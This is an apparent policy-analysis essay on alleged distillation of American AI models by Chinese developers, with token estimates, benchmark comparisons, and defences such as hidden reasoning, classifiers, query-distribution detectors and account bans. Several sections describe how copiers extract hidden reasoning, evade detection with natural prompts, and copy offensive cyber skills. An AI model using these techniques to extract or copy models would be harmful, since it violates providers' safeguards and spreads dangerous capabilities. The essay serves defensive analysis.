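In February, Lambert estimated on Interconnects what the first campaigns could have contributed. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives about 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, the fine-tuning collection for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought that making it ten times larger would be very reasonable. The table applies his assumption to each campaign separately, and to Alibaba's later one:

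| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens (billions) | Multiple of Olmo 3's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 2–4 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 130–325 | 7–16 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,510–3,775 | 76–189 |

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an exchange, because an agent usually sends the model a new request after every command it runs. The most demanding tasks that Zhou and colleagues built took 45 turns on average. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges was a single turn in a task of that length, they came from only about 290,000 tasks. Under Lambert's assumption, Claude would then have written at least 450,000 tokens for each task, which seems high. Epoch AI uses a lower figure for tokens per exchange and suggests MiniMax may have obtained about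 100 billion tokens.

A copier can also collect many more tokens than it trains on. Lambert says that in most distillation, a model processes and refines existing data, using a lot of text to produce a few high-quality training tokens.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team. The exchanges could contain nearly as many tokens as the 4 billion that Epoch AI estimates were enough to train the models distilled from R1, so the effect isn't obviously negligible by volume, though DeepSeek used some of them to ask Claude for grades or politically safe wording. The DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in September was about 80 times as large, so Lambert's judgment doesn't apply to it.

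Several companies could therefore have collected more than enough text for a normal round of fine-tuning, but the volumes aren't evidence that the text was useful. Lambert expects that Claude's agentic skills were the most valuable thing to copy in February, because no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at them.

### The White House memorandum and GLM 5.1

In a memorandum dated 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He wrote that the campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. He also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at much lower cost.

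Lebovic (2026) responded the next day with a counterexample in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. Zhipu's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 on ten tasks that involved finding and exploiting security flaws. The tasks used real flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank.

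The test is hard to prepare for, because the flaws aren't public and a model either exploits one or doesn't. So GLM 5.1's advantage probably didn't come from training on benchmark questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also beat Opus 4.6, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop when compressed beat it on some tasks.

The result shows that a distilled model can do at least as well as its teacher on some tasks. Such models may still fall short overall, and Lebovic says the tasks don't represent the full range of a model's abilities. He also found that two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better than GLM 5.1. Ten tasks are too few for small differences to mean much.

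It's also unclear what effect distillation had. If GLM 5.1 is really better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws, imitation of Opus 4.6 can't fully explain its ability, and Zhipu's own RL or another teacher may also have contributed. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train both Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, yet the large Qwen 3.5 model did very badly on Lebovic's tasks despite good scores on public benchmarks. Alibaba may have collected more or better data for the later model, or improved something else.

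### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot tested it against leading American models on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. CyberScoop reported that Moonshot said K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

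The White House said Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable 5, but offered the public no proof. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. Lambert also thinks K3 came too early to have learned from Fable 5.

The timing is a good argument against Fable 5 as a major source, because thirty-seven days is far too short to pretrain a model of this size on another model's answers. It's a weaker argument against a late round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers, since a company can quickly switch to copying a different model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

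Anthropic's September report supports Moonshot on this narrow point. Its account of Moonshot's campaign concerns Opus models. The only attempt it describes to copy a Fable model was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. But the report also makes it more likely that K3 learned from older Claude models. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot by February and 23 million more between May and July, some of them presumably before K3's release.

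Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), calls the model "somewhat distilled" but says its size explains many of its gains. He thinks it is further behind American models in pretraining than in the later stages of training. Distillation may have contributed to this pattern, since developers mostly use it in those later stages, but Moonshot's own RL would have the same effect.

### How far K3 lags on different tests

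If K3 had learned mainly what public benchmarks measure, it should look closer to American models on those benchmarks than on others. To find out, scaling01 compared two summaries of many test results. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a wider set of benchmarks and takes account of how hard each one is. For each index, scaling01 calculated how long ago American models had reached K3's level:

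| Index | Compared with the nearest American models | Compared with fitted trends |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

K3 therefore looks three to four months closer on the index that emphasises coding and agents. Other estimates are closer to the ECI's. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* puts the lag at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine, and Mowshowitz puts it at four months or more, most likely six. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no serious tests of mathematics, and none of long documents or cybersecurity.

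The size of the difference between the indexes is uncertain. The two are closely related across earlier models, so scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict its ECI, and got 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. The preliminary ECI, calculated from individual benchmarks, was 155.5, which is lower than predicted but within the interval. For comparison, Fable 5's ECI is 160.

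The ECI also isn't designed to detect uneven copying. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability $\theta$, the benchmark's difficulty $d$ and a slope $a$, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

The index gives each model a single capability, $\theta$, for all benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has a capability of 160 in coding and 150 in mathematics, and that both benchmarks have a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. The student would score 73% in coding and 27% in mathematics. The best single $\theta$ is 155, which predicts 50% on both. The index would therefore make the student look average and hide the unevenness expected of a narrow copy. The errors in the individual predictions would reveal it, but only if the benchmarks include things the copier neglected.

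### Separating distillation from other causes

A developer that did RL only on coding tasks would get a similarly uneven model, so unevenness alone wouldn't show that a model was distilled. To tell the two cases apart, scaling01 suggests testing abilities that American developers block. Safety filters make it hard to collect good answers about cyberattacks or dangerous biology, so a distilled model should be weaker in those areas than you'd expect from its coding scores.

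GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM 5.1, fits this prediction. In its developer's results, it scored close to Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks. But it only matched Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, on the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test cyberattack skills. These tests allow a model 100 million tokens, four times the larger limit in Lebovic's tasks, so they measure whether it can keep a long operation going.

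This evidence is only suggestive. If Anthropic is right that distillation improves cyber skills even without cyber prompts, a distilled model needn't be weak at cyber tasks. A developer that had done little RL on long cyber tasks would also get this result. GLM 5.1's success on Lebovic's private tasks points the other way, although those tasks were shorter and Lebovic tested a different version of GLM. Zhipu apparently thought GLM's cyber skills were worth improving by imitation. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built hacking challenges from public data on security flaws and had another American company's leading model solve them, with Opus 4.6 as the grader.

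Changes over time don't establish the cause either. In an analysis by scaling01, Moonshot and Zhipu had been improving faster than American developers on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and scaling01 considered whether large-scale distillation was responsible. The same acceleration doesn't appear in the ECI. There are also other possible explanations: developers who are behind know which abilities are possible, public benchmarks are easy targets for RL, and scaling01 had picked the two fastest-improving Chinese developers.

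A model with excellent scores on fresh and private tests may still be a poor general copy. Suppose the benchmarks cover the kinds of task that make up 20% of users' requests, and a student succeeds on 80% of those. If nothing is known about the other kinds, its success rate across all requests could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. In practice abilities are correlated, so the true range is narrower, but distillation on selected prompts can weaken the correlation. Scores also depend on how developers run the tests. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests.

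### How large people think the effect is

American government agencies think the effect is very large. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation the "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that, according to the agencies, the companies have obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. That description is too vague to confirm or correct Lambert's estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil,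 and is especially worried that such gains will soon speed up AI research itself (CNAS, 2026).

Many people who build or test models think the effect is smaller. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, called the concerns largely overblown because distillation is only a small part of training.

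Brand's argument isn't decisive, since DeepSeek's student models got all their gains from one round of fine-tuning. Bakker denies only that distillation explains everything, so his remark is compatible with a large effect. Anthropic's wording is "in significant part", so the new algorithms that reviewers praised in K3 may also have contributed.

American companies also build on Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model, and that Cursor based its Composer 2 model on K2.5. Both companies presumably found this useful, but their cases are no better evidence of how much it helped than the Chinese campaigns are.

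Epoch AI has made the most explicit estimate of the benefit. It guesses that distillation shrinks the disadvantage of developers with about a tenth of their leading rivals' computing power severalfold, but doesn't eliminate it. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so on its own it probably reduced the tokens needed by less than a factor of six. Epoch AI also cites OpenAI's mini models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons, although the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

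Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy. Both cases also involve developers with much better access or more freedom than a company using fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have stayed a roughly constant distance behind American ones on the ECI, and attributes this mainly to a gap in computing power that hasn't changed much. If its guess is right, distillation could help a developer with little computing power a great deal and still leave it months behind.

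## What follows for protecting a model's capabilities

A company that sells access to a model has to give customers the model's answers. But it can decide who receives them, how many each customer gets, and how much of the reasoning comes with them. It can also protect the material it keeps on its own computers. How much each precaution helps depends on what makes copying hard.

### What a provider should guard

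If wide-ranging, realistic prompts are scarce, a general-purpose model has some protection against copying without any effort from its provider. This protection is only partial, because student models in the agent experiments improved a good deal with tasks from just four sources.

Limiting the volume of outputs also makes copying harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can get. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, a million single-turn prompts take about 1,500 accounts, and a thousand take two. Agent tasks use more exchanges, so one account could record only about 15 tasks of 45 turns each. Closing accounts sooner makes a broad copy more expensive but hardly affects someone who needs a thousand short answers.

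A developer should also guard its prompts. A copier who obtained its training prompts could send them to any strong model, including an open-weight one, where nobody can cut off access by closing accounts. Customer logs would work just as well. Losing RL environments may be worse than losing either, since a rival can train on them without a teacher model. A developer that buys environments has to protect them partly by contract, because the supplier may also sell to its competitors.

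Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to predict which tasks will matter and choose prompts to cover them, because they can run the model on each task as it comes up. Limits on queries don't help after the theft, so the weights deserve the strongest protection however well distillation works.

The other two views lead to different priorities. If students generalise strongly from a few prompts, guarding prompt collections achieves little, and the provider has to restrict who gets answers at all. If copying is only a first step, leaked answers harm the provider less, because a competitor's progress depends mostly on things the provider can't change by redesigning its interface.

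OpenAI's usage policies now cover more than imitation. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has forbidden customers to use its models to produce training data or tasks for a competing model, grade or rank answers for one, or select its training data, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The bans on making tasks and grading answers matter because a developer could use the tasks and grades in reinforcement learning. A rule won't stop a copier who is already using false accounts, but it gives OpenAI clear grounds for closing them.

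### Narrow dangerous skills

A shortage of prompts does little to protect a narrow skill, because a small set of prompts can cover it. Offensive cybersecurity is the clearest example. Public records of software flaws supply the problems, and a program can check whether an attack worked. Many open models already write good code, so training may mostly need to draw out and improve what they already know.

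Anthropic is particularly worried about this case. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers have released distilled models close to the leading ones without comparable safeguards. Its example is the cyber skills that Zhipu allegedly copied. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable with attack code as its predecessor. We can't tell how much of that increase came from distillation, because Zhipu presumably did its own training too.

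Volume limits are a poor defence here, so the provider has to withhold the answers, for instance by refusing requests for working attacks or by accepting them only from customers it has checked. Anthropic says its safeguards made Zhipu give up on copying a Fable model. But refusing openly harmful requests may not be enough. In OpenAI's experiment, a student trained on exact traces of programming and defensive work became better at exploiting flaws than one trained on summaries. A provider can't refuse all defensive work without denying help to the people who repair software, so it has a reason to hide the model's reasoning even when the task is harmless.

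### The case for hiding the reasoning

Anthropic has also found that a student model learns more from full traces than from summaries of them. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so it's unclear how much it learned from the summaries.

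Hiding a model's reasoning and showing only summaries of it should work best when prompts are scarce. Someone who has plenty of suitable prompts for copying the model can partly make up for the poorer quality of each answer by collecting more answers, but someone with only 500 realistic auditing tasks can't, and loses whatever the summaries leave out.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large improvements in protecting their models against distillation in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic wrote in October that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. It restricted how customers can reuse a model's earlier reasoning and added classifiers to detect attempts to extract that reasoning. The company sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying and charges them for blocked requests. It also reports closing tens of thousands of accounts, some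 less than two hours after they began.

The percentage covers less than "data harvested" suggests. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". So the figure concerns reasoning, and copiers can still collect final answers and summaries. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so its count would fall in the same way if copiers had switched to a method it couldn't see.

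The figure also doesn't measure the effect on the students. Suppose a campaign was collecting ten million exact traces. A 90% cut would leave a million, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models, and a 99% cut would leave 100,000. A student usually learns the most from the first traces, so its abilities would fall by a much smaller percentage than the number of traces.

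OpenAI measured something different. It had six AI models attack its own models and try to make them reveal hidden reasoning. The attackers adapted to the replies they got and knew only what an outside customer could know. 日本時事新聞 gives their average success rates:

| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the answer to an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
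| Behind the answer to the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts on two days in July. At the rates in the first row, that many attempts would produce 8,640 traces under the old defences and 32 under the new ones. But an attacker can choose the easier target, which was the earlier question under the old defences and is the current question under the new ones. The best available rate therefore fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a factor of 60 rather than 270. At 0.9%, 16,000 attempts would produce 144 traces.

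An average over six attackers may also hide one effective attacker. If the average weights all six equally, five could have failed every time while the sixth succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts. At that rate, 16,000 attempts would give the sixth attacker 864 traces, nearly as many as s1's whole collection.

The comparison changes the model as well as the defences, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has since begun applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. The test also took place inside the company, and its results don't measure how much reasoning real customers extract.

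*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) documents that researchers have recovered hidden reasoning from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence can work under one set of assumptions about the copier and fail under another, and that tests without stated assumptions can make it look better than it is. Both companies' figures rest on the assumption that the copier wants exact traces, so they are weak evidence about a copier who trains on reconstructed reasoning, or who uses summaries and then applies RL.

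### What users lose

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers who can't see it have less chance of noticing that an agent is about to do something wrong. He accepts that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an autonomous process has gone wrong. If an agent misreads an instruction and plans to delete a database, someone reading its reasoning may stop it in time, while someone who sees only its commands may not find out until the deletion runs. O’Shei adds that customers pay for the reasoning tokens they aren't allowed to read.

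*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summarizing a reasoning trace can introduce false statements and leave out key steps, which makes users trust it less. The paper instead proposes publishing traces with changes that are hard to notice but spoil them for training. Such a trace could be worse than a hidden one for someone auditing an agent, because a person who knows the reasoning is missing will at least look for other evidence.

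Hiding a model's reasoning traces also hinders outside research. According to Interconnects, fear of distillation probably led Google to stop showing Gemini's traces, which prominent early research on reasoning had used.

Protecting a model's reasoning can also burden developers who never look at it. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's interface returns an error when a developer's software sends back earlier reasoning after changing the messages, tools or instructions that came before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such changes have legitimate uses, such as shortening a long conversation. Developers can have the affected reasoning removed instead, but the model may then have to repeat work, which the customer pays for. OpenAI made a similar change, and 日本時事新聞 notes that the extra work can cause delays and worse answers.

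Classifiers also block legitimate requests. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of them, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million, and it charges for the blocked ones. OpenAI's report doesn't include this rate, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate requests it blocked to reach 0.2%.

The restrictions do help protect users' privacy. Reasoning can contain private information, and on several recent Claude models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can have the model read it again. Someone who obtains a leaked transcript therefore can't use the encrypted reasoning in it. A provider could reduce the loss of oversight by giving full reasoning traces to customers it has checked, though it would have to trust them not to share the traces.

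### Comparing a batch of queries with ordinary traffic

A single query rarely reveals that someone is copying a model. A question about a drug's side effects, for example, could come from anyone. Thousands of queries together may reveal more. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested a way for a provider to compare a batch of queries with its normal traffic.

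The provider first converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar queries get similar lists. A function $k$ then scores the similarity of any two queries. If $x$ and $x'$ are random queries from normal traffic, and $y$ and $y'$ are random queries from the new batch, the distance between the two is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

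Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between a batch of queries and normal queries by comparing their average similarities. Suppose two normal queries have an average similarity of 0.30. In an ordinary batch, the queries also have an average similarity of 0.30, both to each other and to normal queries, so the distance is zero. If a copier's queries average 0.50 among themselves and 0.28 against normal ones, the distance is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.28, or 0.24.

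Small differences also arise by chance. The researchers therefore compared many pairs of normal batches and set the alarm at a distance that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. The provider needs no examples of copying to do this. In the main tests, each batch had 1,500 queries, and the copiers' queries came from published methods that use medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text based on Wikipedia. These are the results for the new detector and two older methods:

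| Detector | False alarms | Caught at 5% copying | Caught at 10% copying | Caught at 100% copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The column headings give the share $\rho$ of the batch that came from the copier. The detector does worse when $\rho$ is small because the true distance is $\rho^2$ times what it would be for the copier's queries alone. At 5%, the 0.24 in the example becomes 0.0006, which is hard to tell from chance. A provider should therefore get better results by testing accounts that appear to belong together than by testing all its traffic at once.

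Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when copying is rare. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 batches, and 100 of them contain 5% copying. The detector would catch 59 of these and raise about 300 false alarms, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. The Mahalanobis method would catch about 70 but raise more than 14,000 false alarms, far too many for people to investigate.

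The normal traffic in the tests was narrower than a commercial provider's. In some comparisons it consisted of film reviews or news stories, and unrelated questions are easier to spot among those than among the requests sent to a general chatbot. The detector did worst when the copier's queries were close in meaning to the normal ones.

Like the factor $C$, the detector's distance depends on how far the copier's prompts $D$ differ from what users send, $U$. A copier with realistic, varied prompts would get a better general copy and would also look more like an ordinary group of customers. Prompt-based detection therefore works best against copiers whose prompts would have made a poor general copy anyway.

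Monitoring requests may work better against someone who wants to copy one skill, because a large number of requests about the same kind of work is unusual. But copying a narrow skill may not require many prompts. Many legitimate companies also send a provider only one kind of request, so sending such requests doesn't prove that someone is copying the model.

Providers have evidence that doesn't depend on the prompts, including network addresses, payments and links between accounts. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses such links to close accounts in groups, thousands to tens of thousands a week. Those figures don't show what share of the copying OpenAI stops.

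### Ten defences on the same test

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten defences against several methods of copying. The teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the student was one with 7 billion. Most copying methods drew their queries from a pool of real chat messages and public test questions, but one generated its own using templates and follow-up questions.

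| Type of defence | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious queries | 3 | MMD and one other recognised the generated queries, but queries from the pool looked largely like ordinary use |
| Altering answers to spoil them for training | 3 | Effects varied with the copying method |
| Putting a hidden mark in answers that a student should inherit | 3 | The mark often didn't show up in the student |
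| Testing whether a finished model is a copy | 1 | The test didn't reliably rank copies above unrelated models |

The first result is evidence that natural prompts are harder to detect. It also suggests that a copier may not need scarce prompts to avoid detection, because the pool of prompts came from public collections. Such prompts wouldn't be enough to copy an agent that works in a company's own systems, but they may be enough to copy a narrow set of capabilities.

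Antidistillation sampling hindered the copier who generated queries but barely affected two others. In the earlier experiments, it had lost most of its effect on a small student after RL. Another method, which rewrites the teacher's traces, harmed students more consistently, but only modestly. A provider doesn't know which copying method it will face, so it can't count on a defense working as well as it did in the best case.

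In a separate test with Llama models, the benchmark's researchers varied the number of queries from 100 to 10,000. The student's accuracy stayed about the same with ordinary fine-tuning, rose slightly with another method and fell with the other two. This suggests that a limit of several thousand queries won't stop someone who only needs to bring out skills the student already has. Volume may still matter for a broad copy, because the student in this test was already a capable model that could follow instructions, and the extra queries were of the same kind as the others.

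### Companies that resell access

The strongest objection to relying on the scarcity of realistic prompts is that resellers can collect them. A company that passes customers' requests to a model and returns the answers can record both. A copier with those records wouldn't have to guess what people want.

There is good evidence of resale on this scale. Anthropic's February report describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and carried distillation traffic alongside ordinary customers' requests. Johnson reports that, according to security experts at Google and elsewhere, Chinese companies buy thousands of accounts for models such as Claude and ChatGPT on black or grey markets.

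The evidence that copiers train on resellers' records is thinner and consists mainly of Anthropic's accusations against SenseTime and MiniMax. No public evidence shows how many resellers keep such records or how much any model improved from training on them.

Even a complete set of a reseller's records contains at most summaries of the model's reasoning. For agents, the records show the results of the commands that ran but not what other commands would have done, although a copier may be able to rebuild the working environments, as Xiaomi allegedly did. The records also cover only that reseller's customers, which matters less if a developer wants to serve those same people. If a Chinese developer hopes to win over Chinese programmers who use Claude through a proxy, their requests are a nearly perfect sample of the $U$ it cares about.

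Resellers can probably supply many of the realistic prompts that a copier lacks, at least for common kinds of work. If so, the scarcity of such prompts protects a model mainly in specialist fields where few people use resellers. Providers would then have to treat resale as a leak of prompts as well as a breach of their terms.

OpenAI now requires companies that connect third parties directly to its models to apply for approval first. The rule doesn't apply to a company that builds a model into a feature of its own application. Such a company may also see users' requests and the model's answers, but OpenAI forbids it to use those answers to build a competing model. The approval rule also doesn't stop the resellers who are already using false accounts, so OpenAI still has to find them.

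### Sharing information between companies

Anthropic argues for a joint defence, because copiers blocked by one provider can move to a model with weaker protection. Companies also have a financial reason to do little, because copiers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model supports the first point, since a copier with its own prompts could switch to another company's model almost as easily. Providers could make switching less useful by warning each other. OpenAI says the flaw behind the July campaign also exists in other companies' models, and it shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum and similar groups, according to Johnson. OpenAI also advises other developers to record successful attacks, rerun them after every update and agree with their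 partners on when to close accounts.

If one provider wrongly reports a company as a copier and the others act on the shared warning, the company could lose access to every leading model at once. The providers also compete with many of the developers they would be excluding, so they have a commercial reason to interpret the evidence broadly. They could reduce the risk by sharing technical details of attacks freely but customers' names only with evidence and a way to appeal. Even if all the providers cooperated fully, developers could still train on the outputs of open-weight models.

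### Proposals for government action

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI supports legislation that would let the American government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract models' capabilities. Sanctions could restrict a copier's access to banks, suppliers and customers, whereas a provider can only close the copier's accounts. They could also deter a large company with foreign business more than losing some false accounts would.

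One objection is that a government would need better evidence than the public has seen against Moonshot and the other accused companies. The benchmark's results suggest that examining the finished model wouldn't settle the matter, because hidden marks often disappear and the test for copies was unreliable. Account records are more promising, but the accuser holds most of them. An independent body could inspect them in confidence, which would address the accuser's security concerns without requiring everyone to take the accuser's word.

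A law would also have to define what it forbids. CNAS calls distillation adversarial when someone extracts capabilities at scale, without authorization, from American systems for a foreign adversary or entities under its control. OpenAI uses a wider definition that includes any systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another model. An American start-up that copied Claude against Anthropic's terms would fall under OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

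An overly broad law could harm ordinary research and business. CNAS notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, that Black Forest Labs distilled its own image model into smaller ones, and that OpenAI offers customers distillation tools. A ban on covert mass access through false accounts would not affect any of these uses, but a ban on training with another model's outputs might. Web pages now contain so much text written by models that a developer could also break such a ban without knowing it.

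OpenAI also wants stricter controls on exports of advanced chips. The case for these is stronger if copying is only a first step, because a developer still needs a great deal of computing power for RL. But if copying takes little computing power, a developer could get much of the benefit with fewer chips, which weakens the case. Distillation alone is a poor justification for chip controls, because they also restrict companies that have never copied anything.

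If prompts and environments are the scarce resource, a government might restrict their sale instead, as Dagher proposes for American data companies that supply Chinese developers. A restriction would raise costs for developers who rely on those suppliers, but it would also give Chinese data companies more customers while they are catching up. It wouldn't affect developers such as Xiaomi and Moonshot that already collect prompts from their own users.
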